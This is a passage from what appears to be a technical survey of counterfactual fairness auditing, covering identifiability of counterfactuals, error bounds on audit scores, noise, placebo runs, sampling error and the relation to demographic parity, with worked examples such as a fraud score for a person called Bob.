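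Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman do not apply their example to an audit, so the calculation below is new. Suppose a classifier accepts people in group 1 if Y is above 0.5 and people in group 0 if Y is above −0.5.

| | Shift | Flip |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accepts a person in group 1 if | U > 0.5 | U > 0.5 |
| Classifier accepts a person in group 0 if | U > 0.5 | U < 0.5 |
| Acceptance rate in each group | 50% | 50% |
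| Switch rate | 0% | 100% |

Under the shift, each person would get the same decision in either group, so the classifier is counterfactually fair. Under the flip, switching groups would reverse everyone's decision. In both cases, the classifier satisfies demographic parity and the average change in the acceptance rate is zero, because under the flip as many people gain from switching groups as lose.

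Intermediate switch rates are also possible. Let Y in group 0 be U + c − 1, minus another 1 whenever U + c exceeds 1. The results are again uniform between −1 and 0, but the switch rate is 2c for c between 0 and 0.5. With c = 0.15, it is 30%. The data are therefore compatible with any switch rate.

Even experiments cannot answer counterfactual questions in general, as Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) note in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) illustrates this with two yes-or-no variables. Suppose 50% of people in each group have a partner in debt. Half of all people might have one whichever group they were in, while the other half would have one in neither. Alternatively, changing groups might reverse the answer for everyone. Assigning people to groups at random would not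 distinguish these explanations, because both would still give 50% in each group and nobody can be in both groups at once.

### What monotonicity adds

The flip differs from the shift in one important respect. Under the flip, a higher U raises Y in group 1 and lowers it in group 0. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that the counterfactuals are identifiable if we rule out such reversals. They credit the theorem to earlier work by Lu and colleagues. Its conditions, besides a known causal graph, are:

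- Y is a single number with a smooth, strictly increasing cumulative distribution.
- Y depends smoothly on its background term, and either strictly increases with it for every value of the parents or strictly decreases with it for every value.
- The background term is independent of the parents, so there is no hidden confounding.

Under these conditions, a person keeps the same rank when the sensitive attribute changes. If F₀ and F₁ are the cumulative distributions of Y in the two groups, someone in group 0 with the value y would have had

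y′ = F₁⁻¹(F₀(y)).

The proof compares two models that meet the conditions and fit the data, with each model's background term converted into a percentile. Both percentiles are uniform and independent of the group, and one always rises with the other. An increasing function that turns one uniform variable into another over the same range must leave every value unchanged, so the two models give each person the same percentile and hence the same counterfactual.

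Bob's income was one standard deviation above the local average, which is about the 84th percentile if incomes follow a normal distribution. An immigrant at the same percentile would have an income of 0.6, which matches the normalizing flow's earlier result. The linear equation gave 0.7, but it implies that incomes are equally spread out in both groups, which can be checked against data. No such check can distinguish the shift from the flip.

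Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, extend the guarantee to whole files and to every counterfactual question about them. Their result requires only the causal order of the variables, not every arrow, but it still assumes independent background terms and mechanisms that never reverse direction. It covers causal normalizing flows, among other models. The observed variables must have a strictly positive density, so the theorem does not cover yes-or-no entries.

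An audit can be wrong if the fitted model is monotone but the real process is not. Javaloy and colleagues justify their flows partly by showing how to rewrite a causal model using only increasing functions, replacing each equation with the percentiles of the variable given its parents. Rewriting the flip this way gives the shift. The rewritten model produces the same data, but the switch rate in the example above falls from 100% to 0%. An auditor who fitted a flow to data from the flip would therefore find a perfect fit and report that the classifier is fair.

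Monotonicity may be reasonable for income, if whatever helps locals earn more also helps immigrants earn more. It is less convincing for performance reviews, where managers might reward assertiveness in men and penalise it in women. An assertive man with an excellent review might then have received a poor one as a woman, and a model that preserved his rank would miss this. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, consider preserving ranks important for fairness because it prevents people from overtaking one another in the counterfactual world. That may be a good property for a method, but it is not evidence that discrimination preserves ranks.

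*Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (Tan, Chen and Du, 2026) uses simulations to show how much error the monotonicity assumption can cause when it is false. A monotone model's mean squared counterfactual error was 0.0017 when the true mechanisms were monotone, but rose to 0.73 when their direction reversed at a threshold. Two other standard models did no better. Tan and colleagues reduced the error to 0.16 with a model that includes a switch that can reverse the direction.

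They also prove that counterfactuals can be identifiable without monotonicity. The theorem requires that each mechanism be invertible, and that any two models that fit the data differ only by a relabelling of the background terms that is the same for all values of the parents. The shift and the flip fail this condition, since relabelling one as the other leaves U unchanged in group 1 but reverses it in group 0. The theorem clarifies what monotonicity contributes, but its condition nearly assumes that the counterfactuals are unique, and an auditor cannot verify it from data.

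### Several background terms

Things get worse when a variable depends on more than one background term. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove an impossibility result for this case. Suppose U has two components, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A scatter plot of many such pairs is a round cloud, and it looks the same after any rotation. Now take the true mechanism f and define a rival that equals f in one group but rotates U before applying f in the other:

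f′(U, A) = f(U, A) in group 1, and f(R(U), A) in group 0.

The rival fits the data exactly as well as the truth, but it gives different counterfactuals whenever the counterfactual changes the group. The only exception is when rotating U makes no difference to f, in which case one background term would have been enough. This holds even with unlimited data, a known graph and no hidden confounding, so the auditor cannot fix the problem by collecting more records.

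For example, suppose an auditor measures income and debt in standard deviations from the local average and treats the pair as a single variable with two background terms, U₁ and U₂. Locals have (income, debt) = (U₁, U₂), and immigrants have (U₁ − 1, U₂). A local with an income of 1 and a debt of 0 would then have had an income of 0 and a debt of 0 as an immigrant. If we rotate (U₁, U₂) by 90 degrees for immigrants, their equation becomes (−U₂ − 1, U₁), and the same person would have had an income of −1 and a debt of 1. Real immigrants' files have the same distribution under both equations.

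This affects two of the methods described earlier, because the hidden variables Z in a CEVAE and the hidden term of a merged node in VACA usually have several components. Without further assumptions, a good fit in either case is little evidence that the estimated counterfactuals are correct.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues restore identifiability by assuming that the mechanism is an optimal transport map, which turns the background terms into the observed values with the least total squared movement. This assumption rules out unnecessary rotations because they would add movement. They tested the idea on ellipses, where the model is given one point and must infer the rest of the curve. An earlier flow by Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues had an average error of 607%, and the new method had 0.76%. But most of the improvement seems to come from the type of network, because a similar flow without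 the optimal transport step had an error of 2.30%. The harder problem for an auditor is that there is no obvious reason why nationality should change people's incomes and debts with the least possible movement.

### Searching for the worst case

Since proving identifiability for each new set of assumptions is laborious, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose estimating how wrong the counterfactuals could be. They train one model in the usual way, then train a second to fit the data equally well while disagreeing with the first model's counterfactuals as much as possible. If the two models disagree widely and the second fits just as well, the data are consistent with counterfactuals that differ by at least that much.

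The obvious objective, a weighted sum of fit and disagreement, proved unstable because the disagreement could grow without limit. They therefore set a target for it and minimised

L = L_fit + (disagreement − target)²,

where L_fit is the usual training loss and disagreement is a normalised mean squared difference. At a value of 1, the two models' counterfactuals differ from each other about as much as a counterfactual typically differs from the actual value. Repeating the training with higher and higher targets shows how much disagreement the data allow.

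They tried this on two simulated examples. In one, the thickness of an image's strokes affects their intensity through a monotone function with a single background term, so the theorem guarantees identifiability. The second model's fit worsened as soon as they encouraged any disagreement. In the other example, a randomly initialised neural network turned two background terms into two outcomes. Here the second model kept a good fit until the disagreement reached about 1, so the worst-case error was about as large as the effect of the intervention.

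An auditor could adapt this method by training the second model to differ from the original in its switch rate instead of its files. This would be more useful, because the effect of a counterfactual error on the score depends on the classifier. Training may fail to find the most extreme rival, so a small difference does not guarantee that no larger one exists. The second model also shares the original's assumptions. If both are monotone flows, they will give the same wrong counterfactuals on data from the flip.

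### Paths that data cannot separate

Average effects are often easier to estimate than individual effects, because an auditor doesn't need to know which local corresponds to which immigrant. But some path-specific effects cannot be identified even on average. For example, Helwegen and colleagues could identify the effects along A → X → Y and A → X → R → Y only together.

Suppose the auditor considers A → X → Y unfair and A → X → R → Y fair. To measure the unfair path alone, the auditor needs the average of

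Y(a, X(a′), R(a, X(a))).

The decision here depends on X(a′), the covariates the person would have had under a′, while R depends on X(a), the covariates the person has under a. The average generally depends on how X(a) and X(a′) are related within one person, and the data never contain both for anyone.

Causal researchers call X a recanting witness because it has to respond to one value of A on one path and a different value on the other. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) cites a general result by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. In a graph without hidden variables, the effect along a chosen set of paths is identifiable if and only if no variable comes right after A on both a chosen path and an excluded one.

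Suppose X follows either the shift or the flip, R is a copy of X, and the black box returns the score X · R. For people in group 0, the average score is 1/3 under both mechanisms. It is still 1/3 if we switch A along both paths, so the combined effect is zero. If we switch A along A → X → Y only, the average becomes E[U(U − 1)] = −1/6 under the shift and E[−U²] = −1/3 under the flip. The effect of the unfair path is therefore −1/2 or −2/3, and the data cannot determine which.

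The problem in this example arises because the black box multiplies X by R. If a black box instead adds separate contributions from X and R, as Bob's fraud score did for income and debt, the average depends only on the separate distributions of X(a′) and R(a, X(a)), which the auditor can estimate if there is no hidden confounding. The auditor can query the black box to check whether the effect of changing X depends on R.

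*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) breaks the total effect into four steps, switching one path at a time. This requires five averages, and only the middle one is generally unidentifiable. It ends the second step and begins the third, so the effects of the two paths through the witness generally cannot be identified separately, but their sum can.

The path A → R → Y avoids the witness, so its effect can still be identifiable. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) gives conditions for identifying such an effect, including independence between certain variables in different counterfactual worlds, which no experiment could test directly. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) also allows for unmeasured confounding if the data contain suitable proxies for the hidden factors. Neither result separates the effects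 of the two paths through the witness.

### Whether autoencoders recover hidden confounders

The positive results above for monotone mechanisms all assume no hidden confounding, whereas the CEVAE is meant for data with hidden factors. Its inventors proved that it estimates causal effects correctly if it recovers the joint distribution of the hidden and observed variables. Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, point out that the proof does not show when the CEVAE recovers that distribution. They studied whether its estimates of average effects approach the truth as the data grow, in settings where a hidden confounder affects a treatment, an outcome and several proxies.

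In the simplest setting, where all the variables followed normal distributions and the relationships were linear, a CEVAE with linear equations and one hidden dimension was provably correct, given unlimited data and perfect training. A much larger version, with neural networks and ten hidden dimensions, also seemed to converge to the right answer. But with linear equations and two hidden dimensions, some starting values led to a wrong effect, and the training objective was indistinguishable from that of runs that found the right one, so an auditor could not have used it to detect the error.

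The CEVAE failed to converge to the truth when the real confounder was binary and the model assumed a normal distribution. An analytical method designed for binary data kept improving with more data, so the data did contain the needed information. This is a concern for audits because an auditor does not know the distribution of an unrecorded factor.

The CEVAE can also fail when proxies are redundant. When Rissanen and Marttinen added near-copies of the proxies to the data, the CEVAE learned to reconstruct the proxies but failed to capture the confounder, because its objective counted the same information twice. Halving the weight on the proxies fixed the problem, but other weights gave wrong answers, and the right weight would be unknown in a real application. The same failure occurred in data modelled on a study of premature infants, where no weight worked consistently. The registers behind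 the welfare data of Helwegen and colleagues probably overlap, so combining them may have made the CEVAE less likely to capture a hidden factor.

These experiments differ from the audit in two ways. In the graphs of Helwegen and colleagues, Z does not affect the sensitive attribute A, so it does not confound A's average effect, and the audit's task is easier in this respect. But the audit also needs a counterfactual for each person, a harder problem that Rissanen and Marttinen did not test.

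Results on autoencoders more generally are mixed. According to *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026), Kivva and colleagues proved in 2022 that broad classes of these models are identifiable under suitable assumptions. Wang and colleagues showed in 2021 that posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns the same distribution for everyone, occurs exactly when the hidden variables are not identifiable. In the simulation by Helwegen and colleagues, the regularisation term fell to zero, which is a symptom of posterior collapse. Rissanen and Marttinen found that partial collapse can be useful because it removes unneeded hidden dimensions.

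Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that the right extra variable in the data can make counterfactuals identifiable despite hidden confounding, which offers an alternative to relying on the autoencoder. Suppose an unrecorded factor affects both income and debt. A recorded variable would help if it accounted for the whole connection between that factor and income. An instrument, which changes income but affects debt only through income, could also work if debt is monotone in its background term. Either kind of variable must vary enough, and an instrument needs at least as many distinct values as income.

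Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald (2026), in *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable*, need only one proxy, but they have to know how it arises from the hidden confounder. In their main case, the proxy W is

W = b(U) + E,

where b gives a different value for every value of the confounder U, and E is independent noise with a known distribution. The proxy must have at least as many dimensions as the confounder. They prove that average causal effects are then identifiable under a mild condition on the noise. In simulations, their estimator generally had a lower error than the CEVAE, especially when the data did not follow normal distributions.

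If the hidden factor is parents' wealth, an auditor might use house prices in the neighbourhood where someone grew up as the proxy, and estimate the proxy's error from a smaller survey that recorded both. This would improve the estimates of average effects. The auditor would still need an assumption about individuals, such as rank preservation, to get a switch rate.

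## Theory: how errors in the mechanism change the score

The error in an audit score depends on the classifier as well as on the mechanism. If the auditor gets a counterfactual input wrong, such as the income Bob would have had as an immigrant, the mistake doesn't affect the score when the classifier ignores income, but it has a large effect when the classifier depends heavily on income. The derivations and worked examples below are new unless credited to a named paper.

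### How far off the score can be

Let xᵢ be a person's actual file, xᵢ* the true counterfactual file and x̂ᵢ the auditor's estimate of it. Suppose the classifier's score s changes by at most L per unit of distance between two files, and each estimate lies within a distance ε of the truth:

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ and ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ*‖ ≤ ε.

Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. By the triangle inequality, the measured change for each person differs from the true change by no more than the gap between the two counterfactual scores:

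| |s(x̂ᵢ) − s(xᵢ)| − |s(xᵢ*) − s(xᵢ)| | ≤ |s(x̂ᵢ) − s(xᵢ*)| ≤ Lε.

Averaging over everyone gives

|measured score − true score| ≤ Lε,

where both scores are mean absolute changes. The same argument works if ε is the average error instead of the largest one, which helps when the mechanism is badly wrong about only a few people.

The classifier 0.65 − 0.5I has L = 0.5. When the auditor underestimated the effect of nationality, Bob's counterfactual income came out 0.1 too high. The bound on the audit's error is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which equals the actual error.

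An error in one equation also spreads to the variables further down the graph. In the version of Bob's file that includes debt, the black box computes 0.5 − 0.4I + 0.3D. Suppose the auditor makes the same mistake about income but has the debt equation right. The debt equation then uses the wrong income, so Bob's counterfactual debt is 0.45 instead of 0.50. His fraud score rises by 0.115 instead of 0.17. Income accounts for 0.04 of the error and debt for the other 0.015. The bound is 0.5 × √(0.1² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.056, slightly more than the actual error of 0.055.

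The auditor knows neither L nor ε. Queries with pairs of similar files show how steep the score is in the places tested, but it could be steeper elsewhere. The auditor can't determine ε from the data, because mechanisms that fit equally well can imply different counterfactuals. It is more practical to ask how large the errors would have to be to account for the whole finding. If the measured change is 0.10 and L is 0.5, the counterfactual incomes would have to be wrong by at least 0.2 on average for the true score to be zero. People who know the labour market can judge whether errors that large are plausible.

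### Related theorems about training

Two published results contain similar bounds, but both concern the training of fair predictors, not the auditing of existing ones.

*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one that proposed causally consistent flows) describes a method that runs a possibly unfair predictor on a person's actual file and on the estimated counterfactual file, then averages the two outputs, weighting each by the size of its group. With the true counterfactuals, the combined predictor is perfectly fair. With estimated ones, its true mean absolute change is at most Lε (Theorem 3.6), provided that the background terms are independent of A and that the auditor could recover them exactly from a file if the mechanism were known.

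Suppose there are equal numbers of locals and immigrants, and a developer applies this method to 0.65 − 0.5I with the mistaken effect of 0.1. Bob's combined score is the average of 0.20 and 0.25, or 0.225. Had he been an immigrant, with an income of 0.7, it would have been the average of 0.30 and 0.25, or 0.275. The remaining unfairness is 0.05, which is half the original amount and equals Lε.

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, train a network to generate counterfactual files and then penalise a predictor h for treating actual and generated files differently. Their lemma is

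E[(h(x) − h(x*))²] ≤ C · E‖x* − x̂‖² + R,

where C is the predictor's Lipschitz constant and R is the largest average squared difference that any of their generators finds. In other words, true unfairness is at most the counterfactual error plus the measured unfairness. This is close to what an auditor needs, but it covers only one direction. It limits how much unfairness a low score can hide, and gives no protection to a fair classifier that gets a high score.

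The printed proof also applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, which is not valid. If C, the measured change and the counterfactual error all equal 1, the true change can be 2, so its square can be 4, but the printed bound is 2. Replacing C with 2C² and R with 2R gives a correct bound. The correction does not affect the main idea that better counterfactuals and a smaller penalty together ensure more fairness.

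Ma and colleagues give one of the few figures for ε. If the auditor is unsure only whether the mechanism preserves or reverses people's ranks, the two candidate values for a variable differ on average by at most twice its standard deviation in the counterfactual group. If immigrants' incomes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average difference is up to 0.2, which is enough to account for the measured change of 0.10 above.

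### A fair classifier that fails and an unfair one that passes

The bound Lε cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose X = 2A + U, but the auditor estimates the effect of A as 1.5, so every counterfactual X is off by 0.5. The three classifiers below all have a slope of 0.1 in X, so Lε = 0.05.

| Classifier | True change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1(X − 2A) | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1(X − 1.5A) | 0.05 | 0 |
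| 0.1X | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The first classifier equals 0.1U, so it is perfectly fair. But when the auditor switches A from 0 to 1, the auditor adds only 1.5 to X while the classifier subtracts 2, so the measured output falls by 0.05. The second classifier subtracts 1.5, the same wrong value that the auditor adds, so the measured change is zero, although switching A really raises the output by 0.05.

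This matters if developers can train against the auditor's mechanism. A developer who tries to lower the measured score will move towards the second classifier. The auditor's error, which could otherwise have raised or lowered the score, then hides unfairness. The combined predictor for Bob has the same problem. An auditor who also uses the mistaken effect of 0.1 would find a combined score of 0.225 for him under either nationality and would report no unfairness.

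Ma and colleagues faced a version of this problem with Adult, a public income dataset. They had no true counterfactuals, so they measured fairness with the same kind of generated counterfactuals they had used in training. Measured unfairness fell as they increased the weight on the fairness penalty. This confirms that the penalty worked as intended, but it could not have revealed an error in the generator. They recognised this difficulty and did not use real data to rank their method against others.

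An auditor can reduce the risk by keeping a second mechanism private. If the estimated effect of A in that mechanism were 1.8, the second classifier would score 0.03 instead of zero. The protection is limited because two mechanisms that omit the same confounder may both be wrong by about the same amount.

### Yes-or-no decisions

The bound fails for yes-or-no decisions because a tiny change in someone's file can move them across the cut-off, and no finite L describes such a jump. If the classifier flags anyone who scores above 0.50, and everyone's true counterfactual score is 0.51 but the auditor estimates 0.49, an error of 0.02 makes every estimated counterfactual decision wrong. If nobody was flagged originally, the measured switch rate would be 0% and the true rate 100%.

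A different bound is available when a smooth score lies behind the decisions. The auditor gets a person's counterfactual decision wrong only if s(x̂ᵢ) and s(xᵢ*) fall on opposite sides of the cut-off c. Since the two scores are at most Lε apart, the true one must then be within Lε of c. Hence

|measured switch rate − true switch rate| ≤ share of people with |s(xᵢ*) − c| ≤ Lε.

The auditor cannot observe the true counterfactual scores. But whenever a true score and its estimate fall on opposite sides of the cut-off c, the estimate must also be within Lε of c. The auditor can therefore count the estimated scores within Lε of c instead, and the bound still holds.

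Suppose Lε is 0.06 for the six people in the earlier table, with the cut-off at 0.50. Only Carla and Deniz, whose switched scores were both 0.45, are close enough to the cut-off for the error to change their results. Both counted as switches. If both results are wrong, only Anna switches, so the true switch rate is between 17% and 50%, even though the mean absolute change is off by at most 0.06.

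In a larger population, the bound depends on how many people score near the cut-off. If counterfactual scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and Lε is 0.05, the switch rate can be off by up to 10 percentage points. If the scores are four times as dense around the cut-off, the error can reach 40 percentage points. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different setting. Across models sampled at random from a set with nearly equal accuracy, decisions changed most often for people near the cut-off.

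Some black boxes return only the decision, so the auditor cannot see how close a person is to the cut-off. The auditor can still submit variations of the counterfactual file within a distance ε and check whether any of them gets a different decision. This does not require L, but a file with many entries has too many variations for the auditor to try all of them.

### Random errors in abduction

So far, the error in X has been the same for everyone. Abduction can also be noisy, with errors that differ from person to person and average zero. These errors leave some group averages unchanged but inflate any score that measures each person's change.

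Suppose A has no effect on X, so everyone's true counterfactual file is the same as their actual file. The auditor's mechanism returns X + e instead, where e is standard normal noise. A classifier with a slope of 0.1 and no input for A then changes its output by 0.1e. The average change is zero, which is correct. But the average absolute change is

0.1 · E|e| = 0.1 · √(2/π) ≈ 0.08.

A perfectly fair classifier therefore gets a score of 0.08, and auditing more people will not reduce it. The noise also affects switch rates. If X is standard normal and the cut-off is at the median, the noise reverses the decisions of 25% of people.

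The inflation shrinks as the true effect grows, so subtracting 0.08 from every score would be the wrong correction. With the same noise, a true change of 0.10 for everyone would measure about 0.117, and a true change of 0.30 would still measure 0.30. Noise therefore exaggerates unfairness most for classifiers that are nearly fair. The group average is unbiased only because the score is linear in X. If the score is nonlinear, noise can shift the average too.

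The autoencoder is a common source of noise. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which draws the hidden variables at random from the encoder's distribution. The decoder can add more noise. In the welfare model of Helwegen and colleagues, one unit of income is €100,000, and the decoder's standard deviation for a continuous variable is at least 0.1. An income drawn from this decoder would therefore have a standard deviation of at least €10,000, in a population whose main source of income averaged about €1,500.

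The auditor can reduce the inflation by generating many counterfactual files per person and averaging the change in output before taking its absolute value. In the example above, 25 independent draws would cut the false score from 0.08 to 0.016. Using the same random draws for the actual and switched versions works better here, because the two files are then identical when A has no effect.

Some researchers regard part of this randomness as real. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student whose homework suffers because of a distracting neighbour. Their counterfactual keeps the student's underlying ability but redraws the disturbances at random. Fairness then requires each group to have the same distribution of predictions at a given level of ability, though an individual student's prediction may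 change. Under that definition, the classifier in the noise example is fair, and the mean absolute change is the wrong test for it.

### The placebo run

The auditor can find out how much of a score is noise by running the procedure without switching A. The mechanism infers each person's background terms and regenerates the file with the actual value of A. The auditor then compares the black box's outputs for the original and regenerated files. In the noise example, this placebo run would also give a score of 0.08, so the auditor would see that switching A had added nothing to the score.

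The idea rests on composition, an axiom of causal models under which setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway should change nothing else. Monteiro and colleagues turn this into a test for image models by measuring the distance between an original image and its regenerated version. They also repeat the regeneration several times to make the distortions easier to see. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe such a test as a measure of reconstruction error. For an audit, it makes more sense to compare the black box's outputs, because an error in an entry the classifier ignores doesn't change those outputs.

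In audits of language models, comparing against a placebo can change the conclusion. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased a sentence, as a placebo, it changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share. They also reanalysed an earlier study of clinical models and found that only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect beyond the placebo. However, they still detected a clear gender bias in a task where models guessed people's occupations from their biographies. These audits edit text directly and use no causal mechanism, but the problem of separating an effect from general instability is the same.

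Their test for switch rates is easy to apply here. The auditor resamples the audited people with replacement 1,000 times, keeping each person's switched and placebo results together. The auditor then computes the switch rate minus the placebo rate in each sample and checks how often the difference is zero or less.

A switch rate that barely exceeds the placebo rate is still weak evidence of fairness. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, explain why with a formula for clinical language-model agents, which can give different answers to an identical prompt. In one experiment, an agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of a "yes" for the same case under two demographic descriptions. Two independent runs, one under each description, disagree with probability

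p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = ½(f₀ + f₁) + (p₁ − p₀)²,

where f₀ = 2p₀(1 − p₀) and f₁ = 2p₁(1 − p₁) are the rates of disagreement when nothing changes. The formula applies equally to a deterministic classifier with a random mechanism, if p₀ and p₁ are the chances that it flags a person's regenerated file before and after the switch. Suppose switching raises that chance from 30% to 40%. The placebo rates are 42% and 48%, with an average of 45%, and the switch rate is 46%. A bias of 10 percentage points adds only one point to the switch rate, because the formula squares it.

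A signed comparison is much more informative. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend the exact McNemar test, which uses only the cases where the decision changed. When the counterfactual files turn locals into immigrants, a change from unflagged to flagged is as likely as the reverse if the switch makes no difference. A large imbalance is evidence of bias. The test works with a single draw per person but, like other signed measures, can miss effects that cancel out.

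The placebo run detects noise and distortion but not errors in the estimated effect of A. In the example with X = 2A + U, the mechanism with the wrong effect of 1.5 regenerates every file perfectly when A stays the same, so the placebo score is zero but the error of 0.05 remains. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) describes a more extreme case, a model that always returns the original image as the counterfactual. This model passes the composition test perfectly, and it also passes a reversibility test, which checks whether switching an attribute and switching it back restores the original. In an audit, such a model would give a score of zero to any classifier that does not use A directly.

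### Reconstruction error

Helwegen and colleagues compare two generated files. This removes the reconstruction error completely only if both files have the same error and the classifier responds to it equally in both.

For example, suppose the fraud score stops falling once income reaches 0.8, so it is 0.65 − 0.5 · min(I, 0.8). Bob's real income of 0.9 gives a score of 0.25, and his true counterfactual income of 0.7 gives 0.30, so the true change is 0.05. The decoder produced incomes of 0.86 and 0.66, both 0.04 too low. An income of 0.86 still gives 0.25, because the score is flat above 0.8, but 0.66 gives 0.32. The measured change is therefore 0.07 instead of 0.05, even though both incomes have the same error.

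Comparing two generated files doubles the worst-case bound. If each file may be off by ε, the errors can push the two outputs in opposite directions, and the measured change can be wrong by up to 2Lε. The comparison is still sensible when the errors are mostly shared, which the auditor can partly check by looking at the placebo run for each group separately.

Reconstruction also tends to underrepresent unusual people. In an experiment based on data about premature infants, Helwegen and colleagues found that the autoencoder generated fewer extreme outcomes than the true distribution, and suggested that it might have trouble with less common profiles. This would be a serious weakness in an audit of a fraud model, which may flag those profiles most often.

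### Queries unlike any real file

Even a small error in the mechanism can produce a file that no real person could have, such as a pensioner with a student's income and a child's education. The black box will still return a score, but its developers never trained it on such cases. Zhou and colleagues point out that a predictor can perform much worse outside the range of its training data. In the bound, L may be much larger there, so a modest error in the file can cause a large error in the score.

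The auditor can check for this problem by comparing the switched files of locals with the real files of immigrants. If A is independent of the background terms, the two should have the same distribution. In the example with X = 2A + U, if U averages zero, the real files with A = 1 average 2, but the switched files average only 1.5. With enough data, the auditor would notice the difference. If a common cause affects both A and the file, the comparison is valid only among people with the same value of that cause. A match does not prove that the counterfactuals are right, since the shift and the flip from the earlier example both pass this check.

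Zhou and colleagues improve their own predictor by training it on both real files and generated counterfactual ones. An auditor cannot retrain someone else's classifier, but can train a separate model to distinguish counterfactual files from real ones. The auditor can then remove the least realistic files and report how the audit score changes. The new score covers fewer people, and it may exclude those whose lives nationality affects most.

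*FlipTest* (2019) avoids unrealistic queries in a different way. It uses an optimal transport map to turn one group's files into the other's, and compares the black box's outputs before and after. If the map is good, the resulting files look like those of real members of the other group. The earlier objection to optimal transport still applies, though, because nationality need not change people's files as little as possible.

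Sometimes the true counterfactual is unlike any real file, because no immigrant in the data resembles Bob in other respects. The output then shows how the classifier extrapolates, and the mechanism has to extrapolate too. Ma and colleagues rule this out by assuming overlap, meaning that both values of A occur among people with the same covariates.

### Sampling error

Examining a limited number of people causes one error in the score, and fitting the mechanism to limited data causes another. With a fixed mechanism, the first error shrinks as the auditor examines more people. For 1,000 people and a switch rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points.

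The error in the fitted mechanism does not shrink as the auditor examines more files, because everyone's counterfactual contains the same wrong coefficient. Suppose U is standard normal and the auditor estimates the effect of A on X from 100 people in each group. The standard error of the effect is √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.14, so with a slope of 0.1 the typical error in the audit score is about 0.014. It stays at 0.014 even if the auditor applies the mechanism to a million files. With only eight people in each group, the standard error is 0.5, and an estimate of 1.5 for a true effect of 2 would not be unusual.

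Because the score uses absolute values, this error can only raise a fair classifier's score. Whether the auditor overestimates or underestimates the effect of A, the classifier 0.1(X − 2A) gets a positive score, about 0.011 on average with 100 people per group. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) reports a similar problem with common summaries of how much a model's performance differs between groups. Sampling noise makes these summaries too high on average, especially when some groups are small. Bootstrap intervals do not solve the problem, since resampling adds more noise and the intervals often miss the true disparity.

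A published margin of error may cover only part of the uncertainty. Helwegen and colleagues reported a fairness score of 0.71 ± 0.002 for their logistic regression, where 0.002 is the standard deviation over 20 repetitions with new samples from the autoencoder. The small margin indicates that the random draws hardly affected the score, but it does not cover error from a wrong graph or from a hidden variable that the autoencoder failed to capture.

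An auditor can include the uncertainty in the fitted mechanism by resampling the training data, refitting the mechanism each time and repeating the audit. This is slow for neural networks. The welfare autoencoder took about 50 minutes to train on a four-core computer, so 200 refits would take about a week. The results would still need a correction for the upward bias of absolute values.

Individual-level fairness also needs more data than a comparison of group averages. Generali Lince and colleagues adjust an existing predictor by comparing groups among people of similar ability, and prove that with high probability its remaining unfairness is at most a constant times

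(log n / n)^(1/3),

where n is the number of people used for the adjustment. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes eight times as many people, whereas halving the standard error of an average takes four times as many. The difficulty is that narrow bands of ability contain few people, particularly from a small group, while wide bands mix people who are not comparable. Their theorem concerns a corrected predictor, not an audit, and it assumes that the formula for inferring ability from a person's file is already known. An auditor who has to estimate that formula faces its errors as well.

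## Theory: what can be concluded without a mechanism

Most of the errors described so far come from the estimated mechanism, so an auditor might hope to do without one. Anyone with a log of decisions can compare acceptance rates between groups without counterfactual files. Some researchers have argued that this comparison is nearly as good as a counterfactual audit.

### The dispute over demographic parity

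Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, start from a result that is fairly uncontroversial. If the background terms are independent of the sensitive attribute A, a counterfactually fair predictor also satisfies demographic parity:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(a) = y) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′).

The middle equality is counterfactual fairness averaged over everyone. The outer two hold because the background terms have the same distribution in both groups. Kusner and colleagues had already proved a version of this result in the supplement to their original paper.

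Conversely, Rosenblatt and Witter claim that a trivial modification makes any predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair. They take the predictor's output as the person's background term, which should be independent of A, and demographic parity ensures that it is. A new predictor then returns this term unchanged. Switching A does not alter background terms, so it cannot alter the new prediction.

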